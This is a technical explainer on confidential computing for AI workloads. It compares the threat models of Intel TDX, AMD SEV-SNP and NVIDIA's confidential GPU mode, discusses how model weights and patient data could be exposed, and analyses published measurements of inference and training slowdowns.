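A dishonest log operator could show the hospital one list and everyone else another. To catch this, independent observers have to compare the signed values they receive. They also have to read the logged code, because a log can be consistent and still contain harmful code. Some AI services publish code and logs for this purpose.

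The model owner can keep the weights private and log only their hash, provided that the measured software checks the weights against that hash before loading them. The hospital then knows that it gets the same model as other customers, but not how good the model's advice is. The provider's start-up firmware needs the same treatment as the rest of the software. If the provider keeps that firmware closed, the hospital can check that the firmware's hash hasn't changed since last week, but it can't independently verify that last week's version was safe.

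## Which attackers is the hardware designed to stop?

A threat model defines which attackers a design should stop and which are out of scope. Chip makers use it to decide what counts as a flaw, and they may never release a fix for an attack outside it. The hospital and the model owner therefore need to know what it excludes.

AMD's white paper on SEV-SNP treats the processor, its security coprocessor and the software inside the virtual machine as fully trusted. It treats everything else as malicious, including the host's software, other virtual machines and PCIe devices, and assumes that these may work together. Intel's white paper on TDX makes a similar division and describes two attackers. The first uses only software and can be an administrator, a technician or a compromised hypervisor. The second is an employee of the cloud provider who attaches equipment to the memory bus.

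Nertney and Mandakolathur list software attacks, replays, attacks on the cryptography and "basic physical attacks" as in scope for NVIDIA's confidential mode. They exclude "sophisticated physical attacks" but don't say how they distinguish the two. Their main example of a physical attack is recording PCIe traffic with a bus analyzer, a common tool in the industry.

In 2025, researchers attacked Intel and AMD processors with interposers on the memory bus. Intel replied that its memory encryption does not protect against such attacks, and repeated this in October (Intel, 2025), when researchers extended the attacks to newer processors. AMD took the same position in a bulletin, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), and planned no mitigation.

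In the table, "covered" means that the maker says its design addresses the attacker, and "unclear" means that its documents are silent or vague.

| Attacker | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | NVIDIA confidential mode | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another tenant | Covered | Covered | Covered | White papers by Intel, AMD, and Nertney and Mandakolathur |
| Compromised hypervisor | Covered | Covered | Covered | Same white papers |
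| Administrator using software | Covered | Covered | Covered | Same white papers |
| Malicious device | Covered | Covered | Covered, except for the GPU itself | Same white papers |
| Someone tapping PCIe | Unclear: Intel names only the memory bus | Excluded: the virtual machine must encrypt its own traffic | Covered | Same white papers |
| Someone tapping the memory bus | Excluded | Excluded | Unclear: a stated goal, but left to the processor makers | 2025 replies by Intel and AMD; Nertney and Mandakolathur |
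| Someone opening the chip package | Unclear: not mentioned | Excluded, like other physical attacks | Unclear: probably "sophisticated" | Intel's white paper; AMD's bulletin; Nertney and Mandakolathur |
| The chip maker | Excluded: trusted | Excluded: trusted | Excluded: trusted | Same white papers |

The hospital's record passes through both a processor and a GPU, so their combined protection matters more than any single column. Together they protect PCIe traffic, because NVIDIA's software and the GPU encrypt the data that AMD relies on the virtual machine to protect.

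The combination does not meet NVIDIA's stated goal on the memory bus. Nertney and Mandakolathur want to ensure that interposers on PCIe and on DDR memory, the type used in servers, "cannot leak data or code". But they leave the protection of data in the virtual machine's memory to Intel and AMD, which both exclude interposers from the attacks they claim to stop. Both companies do claim to protect against a thief who removes the memory modules and reads them elsewhere.

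None of the threat models protects customers from the chip maker. Outside reviews help, but they have gaps. Google's February 2026 review of TDX left out the source code of MCHECK, an Intel firmware component, because it was not available. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also point to the risk that someone could tamper with a maker's source code, or with hardware on its way to the data center. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 essay by an engineer at Ritual, which builds on TEEs, suggests that a government could order a chip maker to hand over the keys of particular processors. The essay acknowledges that this is speculative, since it assumes that Intel and AMD keep such keys.

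### What the makers leave out by design

The host supplies the virtual machine's processor time, memory, network and power, so it can always stop the service. All three makers exclude this kind of denial of service from their threat models. AMD guarantees that the hypervisor can end a virtual machine at any time without its cooperation, because otherwise a malicious customer could take over a server and refuse to give it back.

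Stopping the service does not reveal the records. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the keys disappear when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets. But while the service is down, the hospital gets no warnings about dangerous drug combinations, so its software has to treat a missing answer as a failure rather than an all-clear.

The makers also exclude flaws in the protected software. Intel's security specification for Linux inside a TDX virtual machine includes everything running there in the trusted computing base. An AI server contains a lot of software, including an operating system, CUDA and a library such as PyTorch for running models. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a bug in the code that reads incoming data. With such a bug, a malformed request could let its sender run their own code next to the weights and the records.

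Software developers are mostly responsible for defending against side channels. AMD says its hardware does not specifically prevent attacks that track a program through the processor's caches, and that sensitive code should be written to resist them. Intel acknowledges in its April 2026 paper on memory protection that the hardware that stops the host from attacking protected memory through the caches can also make such tracking more precise, by revealing which 64-byte line a virtual machine used. Google's review did not examine leaks of memory access patterns.

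Developers can defend against this by writing code whose memory accesses don't depend on the secret. To look up one entry in a table, for example, a program can read every entry and keep only the one it needs. That is practical for a cryptographic library with a table of 256 entries, but the software that splits a patient's record into tokens may have a vocabulary of 100,000 entries, and reading all of them for every token would be very slow.

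AMD also doesn't try to stop fingerprinting, in which the host identifies a running program by its memory accesses or performance. It reasons that customers' data is usually more sensitive than the identity of their software. This is less convincing for a hospital that sends some patients' records to a model specialized in cancer, because a host that identifies the model also learns something about those patients.

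Finally, the hardware doesn't control what the model reveals in its answers. If the company trained its model on another hospital's records and the model repeats one of them, the TEE encrypts and delivers that answer like any other. A customer can also ask a very large number of questions and train a second model to imitate the answers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that a service with a secret model needs defenses against people who try to extract the model from the deployed system, which memory encryption does not provide.

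### When the model owner is the suspect

If the hospital mainly distrusts the cloud provider, the table is fairly reassuring. The hardware is designed to stop a curious administrator at a keyboard, a hacker who has taken over the hypervisor and another customer on the same server. It isn't designed to stop a technician with an interposer, so for protection against that attack the hospital depends on the data center's locks, cameras and staff checks, which the cloud provider usually runs.

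The table has no row for the model owner because the hardware makers trust everything inside the virtual machine, including the software the model owner supplies. The model owner can therefore get the records without attacking anything. A virtual machine has to mark some pages of its memory as shared with the host for network traffic and bounce buffers. On both Intel and AMD processors, one bit in an address determines whether a page is shared. The hardware isn't designed to stop the model owner's software from copying a patient's record into a shared page, where the host could read it.

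The hospital's protection against the model owner therefore depends on someone having inspected the attested code, and a processor with better memory encryption would not help.

If the model runs on the hospital's own server and the model owner distrusts the hospital, the exclusions for physical attacks matter far more than they do in a guarded data center. The hospital's staff can open the server whenever they like and work on it for weeks, and nobody in the building has a reason to stop them.

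### When the thief wants the weights

An attacker who wants a particular patient's record has to reach the right server while the record is there. Every server that runs the model holds the same weights, so an attacker who wants them can target the least protected server and spend months on the attack.

An attacker may be able to steal the weights without copying them out of protected memory. In the key-release arrangement, the host controls the disk that stores the encrypted weights, so it can copy them freely. The key that decrypts them may be only 32 bytes long. A side channel that leaks one byte per second would leak the key in 32 seconds, but would need more than 31,000 years to leak a trillion one-byte weights.

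A thief could also target the service that holds the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over the model owner's cloud account, finds the encrypted weights in storage and edits the rule that controls who may decrypt them, without having to attack the TEE.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also cite a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, which defines five levels of security for model weights. The top two are for models with dangerous capabilities and have to withstand attackers up to the most capable states. At these levels, RAND wants the weights inside a TEE that protects against physical attacks. TDX and SEV-SNP can't meet that requirement on their own, since their makers exclude the most relevant attacks from their threat models. A developer would have to add physical security around the servers.

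Even perfect hardware would not stop a thief who controls the approved software. The software still passes attestation, so it receives the key and decrypts the weights. It can then send them over the network or copy them into a shared memory page.

An employee of the model owner could add malicious code before the program is approved. An outsider could break into the computers that build the program and tamper with it before its hash is approved, or exploit a bug once the program is running. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn that if the key service's list still includes a retired version with a known flaw, a thief who controls a server can start that version, pass attestation and then use the flaw to get in.

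The remedies are mostly organizational. The model owner can keep the program small, have several people review each change, and take old versions off the list as soon as it finds a flaw in them. RAND's top security levels require an audit to check that the code doesn't leak the weights.

### Do the exclusions match the advertising?

Makers sell this technology as protection from whoever operates the server, but the operator also has the easiest physical access to it. After the 2025 attacks, Schneier (2025) objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is exactly the threat secure enclaves are supposed to guard against.

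Intel's documents partly support this complaint. Its TDX white paper counts a technician with access to the memory bus as an attacker, and its table of hardware attacks marks extracting readable data as mitigated. Kodalapura, in an article on Intel's website, lists protection from simple physical attacks such as memory probing as a TDX objective. The Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* says TDX protects virtual machines from "the host and physical attacks". However, Intel's engineers had published the limits of the encryption in 2021, and the white paper says that TDX improves defenses only against a limited set of hardware techniques. But a customer who read only the table would have expected TDX to stop more attacks than Intel was later willing to defend against.

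AMD was more cautious, but its threat table also has a gap. AMD's bulletin cites this table, from the 2020 white paper, for the exclusion of physical attacks. The table lists reading memory offline and corrupting memory on a live bus, but not passively recording a live bus, which is what the researchers did. The white paper calls attacks on the live bus out of scope, but it refers specifically to attacks on integrity. A careful reader in 2020 could have guessed that AMD also excluded passive recording, but the white paper did not state this.

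The gap is widest in NVIDIA's marketing. In March 2026, NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* said the biggest risk for model providers is that the infrastructure's owner will steal the weights, and presented confidential containers as the answer. The post is about companies that run other firms' secret models on their own premises. It lists things the design doesn't protect, including application flaws, denial of service, and network and storage security, but it doesn't list physical attacks. Yet NVIDIA's white paper excludes sophisticated physical attacks from its threat model, and a company that hosts the hardware on its own premises is well placed to attempt one.

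Some people in the field think the technology should never have promised so much. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* quotes Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer, who calls removing the host from the trust boundary a bad threat model. Glaze says the purpose is to make "compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". On this view, a cloud provider would need to involve several employees in a physical attack on its own customer, and one whistleblower could ruin its business.

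That argument is good for a large cloud provider with a reputation to lose, but much weaker for a small hosting company or for a customer that wants to copy the model on its own server. The makers' documents support a promise that the operator's software can't read the data, but not that the operator itself can't, unless someone else controls physical access to the machine.

Intel now advises users to find out how well a platform is physically protected, and has proposed a way for them to learn who owns it. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes a signed statement that a particular Intel platform belongs to a named owner. The hospital could use this statement to avoid sending records to a genuine processor in someone's home. The statement would not help a model owner whose weights are on the hospital's server, because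 the model owner already knows who owns the server.

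## How much does the protection slow inference?

On current NVIDIA GPUs, confidential mode usually reduces an AI service's throughput by 1 to 8% if the service's software is suited to it. With unmodified software, the loss can be a third, and some workloads lose more than half.

The slowdown comes from communication between the processor and the GPU, and between GPUs, not from the GPU's arithmetic. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, found that large matrix multiplications on a B300 GPU ran at 99.8% of normal speed in confidential mode.

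Asad and Grunseid give the most detailed account of where the extra time is spent. They ran each test twice on the same server, disks and B200 GPUs, once in a TDX virtual machine with the GPUs in confidential mode and once in an ordinary virtual machine with the mode off ("unprotected" below). Their employer works in confidential computing and so has an interest in showing small slowdowns, but they also report some losses of nearly 40%.

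### The cost of giving a GPU work

A language model generates its answer one token at a time. Each token requires a pass through all the model's layers, called a step. A server usually handles a batch of requests together, so one step produces one token for each request. During a step, the processor sends the GPU a series of commands, each of which starts a small program such as a matrix multiplication. Asad and Grunseid call these commands submissions.

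Submitting work to the GPU took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode. The paper attributes the difference to the encrypted channel that carries the commands. Waiting for the GPU to finish took almost the same time in both modes.

Twelve microseconds matter because a step can contain nearly 200 submissions. In one test, a single B200 answered eight requests at once with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, running on vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models:

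- The unprotected server produced 1,772 tokens per second. Each step makes eight tokens, so a step took 8 / 1,772 seconds, or 4.51 milliseconds.
- A step has about 185 submissions. At 12.25 extra microseconds each, they add 2.27 milliseconds.
- A step in confidential mode should therefore take 6.78 milliseconds, which gives 1,180 tokens per second.

Asad and Grunseid measured 1,179, a loss of 33%. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because they got the figure of 185 by dividing the measured slowdown by 12 microseconds and don't describe an independent count. They also wrote a test program that imitates a language model and makes 181 submissions per step. Its step time rose from 2.64 to 6.36 milliseconds, or about 20 extra microseconds per submission rather than 12.

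They call 12 microseconds a minimum. When the GPU belonged to a confidential group of eight, a submission took about 31 microseconds. Verma and Drean (2026) report similar tests by Tinfoil in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* On B300 GPUs, a submission rose from 7.4 to 26 microseconds, and the overhead roughly doubled with several GPUs instead of one, though they don't know why.

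Since the extra time per step is fixed, it matters less when the steps are long. Adding 2.27 milliseconds to a 15-millisecond step lengthens it by 15%, about what Asad and Grunseid expect when a busy service runs larger batches. Larger models also have longer steps. On one H200, Verma and Drean measured a throughput loss of 8% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 1% for one with 70 billion.

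### Recovering the loss in software

A CUDA graph records a sequence of submissions, which the processor can replay with a single command. When Asad and Grunseid recorded the whole step of their test program as one graph, confidential mode lengthened the step by 4% instead of 141%.

Real serving programs benefit less from CUDA graphs. vLLM was already using them in the example above, but it splits the recording at every attention layer (where tokens draw on earlier ones), so many submissions remain. With graphs turned off completely, the same server produced 127 tokens per second in confidential mode and 246 without protection.

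The other large loss on a single GPU comes from copying results back. After each step, the processor needs the tokens the GPU generated. Normally it requests an asynchronous copy, so it can prepare the next step during the transfer. In confidential mode, the copy goes through the bounce buffer and blocks the software that requested it, so the next step isn't ready in time and the GPU runs out of work.

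Asad and Grunseid measured this effect on one B200 with Qwen3-8B and SGLang, another common serving program. Throughput fell by 34 to 39%. With 64 concurrent requests, the GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%, which cut its power use from 687 to 543 watts.

The remedy is to have a separate thread wait for the copy while the main thread prepares the next step. NVIDIA has written patches for SGLang that do this. In one single-GPU test, the patches cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which matched the unprotected speed. Asad and Grunseid then ran Qwen2.5-72B on a patched server. With 1 to 32 simultaneous requests, its throughput stayed within 0.6% of normal. Across ten combinations of input and output length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%.

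Asad and Grunseid say that patches and CUDA graphs reduce the loss from 35–39% to under 1%, but they compare an 8-billion-parameter model before the change with a 72-billion-parameter model after it. The larger model would probably have lost less even without the patches. The time-per-token test is better evidence that the patches work, although Asad and Grunseid don't name the model they used for it.

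Yin and Wang, who work at the confidential-computing firm Phala, disagree about the main cause. When they ran Qwen3.6-27B on one B300 with 128 simultaneous requests, protection reduced throughput by 26%. They traced almost all of the lost time to 1,138 small copies from the processor to the GPU, which each took about 1.4 milliseconds instead of 0.03. They ruled out the submission of work to the GPU as the main cause because turning off CUDA graphs slowed the protected and unprotected servers equally.

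The two explanations are partly compatible. In Yin and Wang's test, the time per token rose from 21.5 to 30.2 milliseconds, and 185 submissions per step at 12 microseconds each would account for only about a quarter of that increase. Submissions could still be the main cause of the slowdown with eight requests and short steps. But given the disagreement, Asad and Grunseid's formula, which multiplies the number of submissions by 12 microseconds, is unlikely to predict the loss for every server.

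Yin and Wang also found a simpler remedy, which is to turn off vLLM's asynchronous scheduling, the feature that tries to overlap copying with the next step. It helps an ordinary server but hurts one in confidential mode, where the copies can't overlap anyway. The table gives tokens per second for Qwen3.6-27B with 128 requests:

| Asynchronous scheduling | Unprotected | Confidential mode | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
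| On | 4,522 | 3,550 | 21% |
| Off | 4,153 | 4,104 | 1% |

The 1% loss comes from comparing two servers that both lack a useful feature. The best protected server in this table is 9% slower than the fastest unprotected one, which is the comparison that matters to a company deciding whether to turn on confidential mode. The same caution applies to the loss of only 1.7 to 2.8% that Asad and Grunseid found in a test without the patches, because the design of the model they tested, Nemotron-3-Super-120B, prevents this kind of overlap in either mode.

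Some other common optimizations also increase the overhead of protection. In speculative decoding, the server guesses several tokens ahead and then checks them together, which adds exchanges between the processor and GPU. Verma and Drean found that speculative decoding raised the overhead on a single Blackwell GPU from 21–26% to about 70%.

### Splitting a model across GPUs

When a model needs several GPUs, the encrypted NVLink connections add overhead that better scheduling can't remove. On four B200s, Asad and Grunseid found that bandwidth fell by 11 to 12% when the GPUs' copy engines moved the data and by 18% when the compute engines did. They report a 10% loss for two standard operations in which all the GPUs exchange data, but the losses calculated from their measurements are larger. Bandwidth fell from 185 to 156 GB per second (16%) in one operation and from 149 to 130 (13%) in the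 other.

For small messages, added delay matters more than lost bandwidth. A short write from one GPU to another took 14.5 microseconds in confidential mode, compared with 3.7 without it. Asad and Grunseid attribute this to NVLink encryption, but Verma and Drean found nearly the same delay on Hopper GPUs, which don't encrypt NVLink. Confidential mode added 9 to 13 microseconds per exchange on Hopper and 10 to 15 on Blackwell. So most of the delay probably comes from how the GPU sets up an exchange in confidential mode, and a faster cipher would not remove it.

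How much the protection slows inference depends on how often the GPUs exchange data. With tensor parallelism, they do so in every layer, and splitting the model over more GPUs increases the traffic. Asad and Grunseid tested this with MiniMax-M2.7, which has 229 billion parameters but uses only 6 billion for each token. With the model split over eight GPUs, two sets of five runs gave median losses of 2.8% and 3.6%. With four GPUs, the loss was 1.5%.

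The four GPUs also produced 94% as many tokens as the eight. A company with eight GPUs could therefore run two copies of this model, each on four GPUs, and get almost twice the output with less slowdown from the protection. Verma and Drean likewise recommend splitting a model across fewer GPUs. When Kimi K2.6 handled a single request, a four-way split kept 59% of its normal speed and an eight-way split kept 46%. They used an unpatched version of vLLM, which is why these losses are so much larger.

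The protection also slows inference less when answers are longer. A model processes all the tokens of a prompt at once, so the GPUs must exchange partial sums for every one of them before the answer begins. While writing the answer, they exchange data for only one token per request at each step, so a longer answer spreads the delay from the prompt over more steps. With prompts of 1,024 tokens and 32 simultaneous requests, MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs lost 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens, 10.1% for 512, 7.0% for 1,024 and 1.1% for 2,048. Each figure comes from a single run, and such runs vary by about 2 percentage points. The loss of about 3% given above comes from repeating the 2,048-token measurement.

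Protection slows the hospital's requests more than most, because the hospital sends long patient files and wants short warnings back. Splitting the model differently across GPUs can reduce the slowdown. MiniMax-M2.7 is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. The company can put different experts on different GPUs and have each GPU run the attention layers for its own share of the requests. The GPUs then exchange tokens for the experts but no longer have to combine partial sums for attention.

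Asad and Grunseid compared the two arrangements using answers of 256 tokens:

| Prompt length | Loss with attention split over two GPUs (MiniMax-M2.7, four GPUs) | Loss with attention not split (Qwen3.5-397B, eight GPUs) |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 9.0% | 11.1% |
| 8,000 tokens | 12.6% | 8.3% |
| 16,000 tokens | 11.4% | 2.2% |
| 32,000 tokens | 14.5% | 1.9% |

The opposite trends fit their explanation, but the two columns also differ in the model and the number of GPUs, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the split. Both servers ran with some optimizations turned off, and losses in normal service should be lower.

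### Moving weights and caches

Asad and Grunseid report two different speeds for copying data from the processor to a GPU in confidential mode. In their tests of transfer size and of parallel threads, copying reached about 10 GB per second. Elsewhere they give 3.5 GB per second, compared with 51.6 for an unprotected GPU. They don't explain why the two confidential-mode speeds differ.

The encryption software may be part of the reason. In *LÆGIS* (ISCA 2026), Yang and Jog tested two versions of the OpenSSL library. The newer one raised peak encryption speed from 3.0 to 8.6 GB per second and sped up copying to the GPU by a similar factor. The kind of memory also matters. Verma and Drean measured 4 to 11 GB per second from pinned memory, normally the faster choice, and 15 GB per second from ordinary memory. Yin and Wang measured about 11 GB per second on a B300, so 10 looks more typical of a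 current server than 3.5.

At the slower speed, transferring the patient's 3.3 GB KV cache described earlier would take almost a second instead of a third of a second. The difference hardly affects a service that keeps its weights and caches in GPU memory, because only a few kilobytes cross the connection for each token.

Protection slows services much more when they often load models or move caches. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested one H100 that swapped three models in and out of its memory. Throughput was 45 to 70% higher without protection, so confidential mode reduced it by 31 to 41%, mainly because the weights were encrypted each time a model was loaded.

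Better loading software can shorten the time it takes to load a model. In Yin and Wang's tests on a B300, vLLM's standard loader took 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B in confidential mode. They cut this to 8.4 seconds by opening several CUDA contexts (separate sessions with the GPU) and sending part of the weights through each. This 34-fold speedup is relative to the standard loader in confidential mode, not to an unprotected server.

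Recomputing data can also be faster than moving it. Park and Thans (2026), in *An Empirical Study of LLM Serving in Confidential GPUs*, compared two ways to handle a KV cache that doesn't fit in GPU memory. Moving the cache to CPU memory and back made requests take up to 50% longer than discarding and recomputing it.

### Why the published figures differ

In tests that NVIDIA published in a 2026 blog post on Blackwell, confidential computing reduced throughput by 2.0 to 7.5% for prompts of 1,024 tokens and by 1.0 to 3.6% for prompts of 8,192. The average loss was 3.9%. The tests ran Qwen3.5-397B on B300 GPUs with a patched version of SGLang and 4 to 256 simultaneous requests. NVIDIA says in the post that confidential computing delivers 98% of normal performance, but only two of the 14 results reached 98%. Elsewhere in the post it says "up to 98%", which is closer to the data, although one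 result reached 99%.

NVIDIA says it measured the time to the first token, but the table doesn't include it. That delay matters to the hospital because it includes the time spent processing the prompt. NVIDIA also ran the unprotected server without an SGLang option meant to speed up communication between GPUs. If the option would have made that server faster, the comparison understates how much the protection slows inference.

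Independent measurements on the older H100 vary more. Chrapek and colleagues rented H100 servers from Azure and ran Llama2 7B on vLLM. Throughput fell by 4.4 to 7.5%, with smaller losses for larger batches and longer prompts. Zhu, Yin and colleagues had reported a similar loss, "under 7%" for typical inference, in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024).

In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (July 2026), Wang, Waqas and Smith of Anonym, a Mozilla company, measured a much larger loss on an H100 server on Google Cloud. Throughput fell by 15.0% for Mistral-7B and 17.5% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. They report these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the protected speed instead of the normal speed. The time to the first token rose by 22% for Mistral and 28% for Qwen3.

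Both teams used a single H100 and a model with about 7 billion parameters, but one measured a loss two to three times as large as the other's. The cloud provider, the processor and the pattern of requests all differed. Wang and colleagues didn't profile the server, so we can't tell from their data which of these differences mattered.

| Study | Hardware | Software and model | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|
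| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | vLLM, Llama2 7B | 4.4–7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B | 15.0% and 17.5% |
| Park and Thans | NVIDIA GPUs with AMD or Intel processors | vLLM, several models | 1–13% |
| Park and Thans | Same | SGLang, several models | 3–66% |
| Yin and Wang | One B300 | vLLM with standard settings, several models | 1–28% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | SGLang without patches, Qwen3-8B | 34–39% |
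| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | SGLang with patches, Qwen2.5-72B | About 0–6.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s | SGLang with patches, MiniMax-M2.7, long answers | 1.5–3.6% |
| NVIDIA | B300s | SGLang with patches, Qwen3.5-397B | 1.0–7.5% |

Differences between software versions explain much of the spread in reported slowdowns. Park and Thans found that SGLang slowed more than vLLM, while Verma and Drean found that vLLM slowed more after NVIDIA had adapted SGLang. A slowdown figure for SGLang in confidential mode therefore means little unless the version and its patches are also reported.

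The protection can slow faster GPUs by a larger percentage. If a GPU finishes its calculations in half the time but each submission or copy takes as long as before, the fixed overhead is a larger share of the total time. Yin and Wang saw a loss of about 10% on an RTX PRO 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300, though the B300 was still faster in absolute terms. The comparison is only approximate because the B300 ran a newer version of vLLM.

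The slowdown also depends on the server's load. When Yin and Wang sent a B300 just over one request per second, it lost only 1%, because it had spare capacity. Near full capacity, a moderate loss of throughput can cause a long queue. In the tests by Wang and colleagues with Qwen3-30B-A3B, the server reached its limit at 0.84 requests per second with protection and 1.01 without it. With 32 simultaneous requests, the median wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds in confidential mode and 2.9 seconds without it. They suggest reserving 15 to 25% more capacity as a starting point. Park and Thans found that the increase in total response time was often twice the loss in throughput.

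Small models can run on a confidential virtual machine without a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues tested Llama2 on Intel processors, with some support from Intel. Compared with a server running no virtual machine, TDX reduced throughput by 5.5 to 10.7% on one processor. On two processors the reduction was 12 to 24%, partly because the hardware encrypts data moving between them and partly because the software often puts data in the wrong processor's memory. An ordinary virtual machine reduces throughput by 1.8 to 5.4% on one processor, so the protection itself accounts for only part of the slowdown. For a few short requests at a time, renting a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as renting the processors. The processors lost this price advantage with large batches or long prompts.

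### Encrypting data before the GPU asks for it

Two research proposals aim to hide the time spent encrypting data on its way to the GPU. This is difficult because the processor and GPU both derive the initialization vector (IV) by counting messages, so the processor can't encrypt a piece of data until that data's place in the sequence is known.

*PipeLLM* (2024) predicts which data the GPU will request next and encrypts it in advance. With this method, confidential computing reduced throughput by less than 19.6% on an H100 running models of 13 to 175 billion parameters. When a prediction is wrong, the CPU has to either send empty messages to advance the encryption counter or discard the encrypted data and start again.

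Yang and Jog's design, LÆGIS, stores a separate IV for each 2 MB block of data in the GPU's high-bandwidth memory, so the processor can encrypt blocks in any order. It is meant for programs that need more memory than the GPU has and therefore move data in and out of GPU memory automatically. For these programs, NVIDIA's driver encrypts only about 1.3 GB per second, yet the driver thread is idle 87% of the time, waiting for the next request. LÆGIS uses the idle time to encrypt data that the GPU is likely to need.

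Yang and Jog simulated LÆGIS, a new encryption method, using measurements from an H100. The 16 programs they tested ran 2.22 times as fast on average as in today's confidential mode, and at best 3.13 times as fast. Fetching more data in advance raised the average to 2.74 and the maximum to 5.05. That change alone makes the existing system 1.22 times as fast, so LÆGIS accounts for a factor of about 2.25 in the higher average.

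All these speed-ups are measured against a slow protected system, so they can't be compared with PipeLLM's performance loss, which is measured against an unprotected one. LÆGIS would do little for a model that fits in GPU memory, and NVIDIA would have to change the GPU to support LÆGIS.

Direct access through TDISP would help more services because it removes the bounce buffer. Asad and Grunseid, Verma and Drean, and Yin and Wang all expect it to remove much of the overhead of data transfers between processor and GPU, but none of them could test it. The delays and lost bandwidth on NVLink would remain.

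## Can the training of models be protected in the same way?

Confidential mode also works for training, but training is more demanding. A model answers a hospital's question in seconds, while a training run can occupy many servers for weeks or months. The GPUs must exchange results at every step, and the software regularly writes checkpoints to disk. The training data may also come from several owners who don't trust one another.

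A long training run also encrypts more data under each key. NVIDIA's workaround for the lack of key replacement on Blackwell was to restart the virtual machine, which during training means stopping the run and resuming from a checkpoint.

### One training step

Suppose a company trains its drug-safety model on patient records, using a server with three GPUs. Each GPU holds a full copy of the model and works on different records, which is called data parallelism. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, trace where such a step needs encryption:

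1. The confidential virtual machine groups the records into batches and encrypts them. The data leaves the virtual machine here and crosses PCIe to the GPUs, which decrypt it.
2. Each GPU runs its records through the model and measures the error. This is the forward pass, and nothing leaves the GPU.
3. Each GPU traces the error back through the layers to get a gradient for every weight. This backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass.
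4. The GPUs average their gradients over NVLink. Data derived from the records leaves each GPU here, encrypted on Blackwell but as plaintext on Hopper.
5. Each GPU adjusts its weights by the same amounts, so the copies stay identical.

GPUs often do step 4 with a method called ring all-reduce. Suppose the three GPUs have gradients of 2, 5 and 8 for one weight. The first GPU sends 2 to the second, which adds its own 5 and sends 7 to the third. The third adds its 8 to get 15, then sends this total around the ring to the other two. The sums for other weights start at other GPUs at the same time, so all three are always busy.

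With n GPUs, each exchange takes 2(n − 1) rounds. In each round, every GPU encrypts what it sends and decrypts what it receives, so it performs 4(n − 1) cryptographic operations per exchange. Training software splits the gradients into parts so it can exchange some while the GPUs are still computing others. Lee and colleagues counted 142 exchanges per step for GPT-2 XL, an older language model. With four GPUs, each GPU therefore performs 142 × 12 = 1,704 cryptographic operations per step.

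NVIDIA had not yet released a driver that supported several confidential GPUs in one virtual machine, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own GPU encryption programs. On four GPUs, training steps took 8.7 times as long on average and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL. Combining the model's data exchanges between GPUs into fewer, larger ones reduced the GPT-2 XL slowdown to about 3 times. Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic in hardware, so these results greatly overstate the slowdown on current GPUs.

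### One checkpoint

A checkpoint leaves the protected area twice. The GPU's copy engines first encrypt the weights for the bounce buffer, and the virtual machine decrypts them into its private memory. The virtual machine must then encrypt them again before writing them to disk, because the host controls the disk. Gu and colleagues describe the usual method for disk traffic, in which software such as Linux Unified Key Setup (LUKS) encrypts the data in private memory and copies the ciphertext to a buffer that the disk can read. If the server fails, its replacement has to pass attestation before the company's key service gives it the disk key.

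Saving a checkpoint should not take long. A common training setup saves about 14 bytes per weight, because it also saves a more precise copy of each weight and two running averages. A model with 41 billion weights would then have a checkpoint of 574 GB, or 72 GB for each of eight GPUs. At the 10 GB per second that Asad and Grunseid measured between one GPU and the processor, copying each GPU's share to the processor would take about seven seconds. Encrypting the data and writing it to disk would take additional time.

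Encryption doesn't stop the host from replacing the latest checkpoint with last week's, which is a replay attack on storage. If a hospital had withdrawn its records in the meantime and the company had retrained the model without them, the host could restore the version trained on those records. To prevent this, the system needs a record of the latest valid checkpoint somewhere the host can't roll back.

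### Measurements on eight GPUs

Asad and Grunseid trained two in-house models on eight B200 GPUs and measured a 10 to 13% overhead from confidential mode. That range excludes their result for FP8, which stores each number in one byte instead of the two that bf16 uses. Verma and Drean found larger overheads for fine-tuning, which continues training an existing model. They tested full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, and LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

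| Study | GPUs | Model | Method | Extra time per step | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | 41 billion weights | bf16, tensor parallelism | 13% | 12% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | 41 billion weights | FP8, tensor parallelism | 24% | 19% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | 43 billion weights, mixture of experts | Experts on different GPUs | 11% | 10% |
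| Verma and Drean | Eight H200s | Gemma 4 31B | Full fine-tuning | 22% | 18% |
| Verma and Drean | Eight H200s | Gemma 4 31B | LoRA | 48% | 32% |
| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s | Llama 3.3 70B | Full fine-tuning | 27% | 21% |
| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s | Llama 3.3 70B | LoRA | 42% | 30% |

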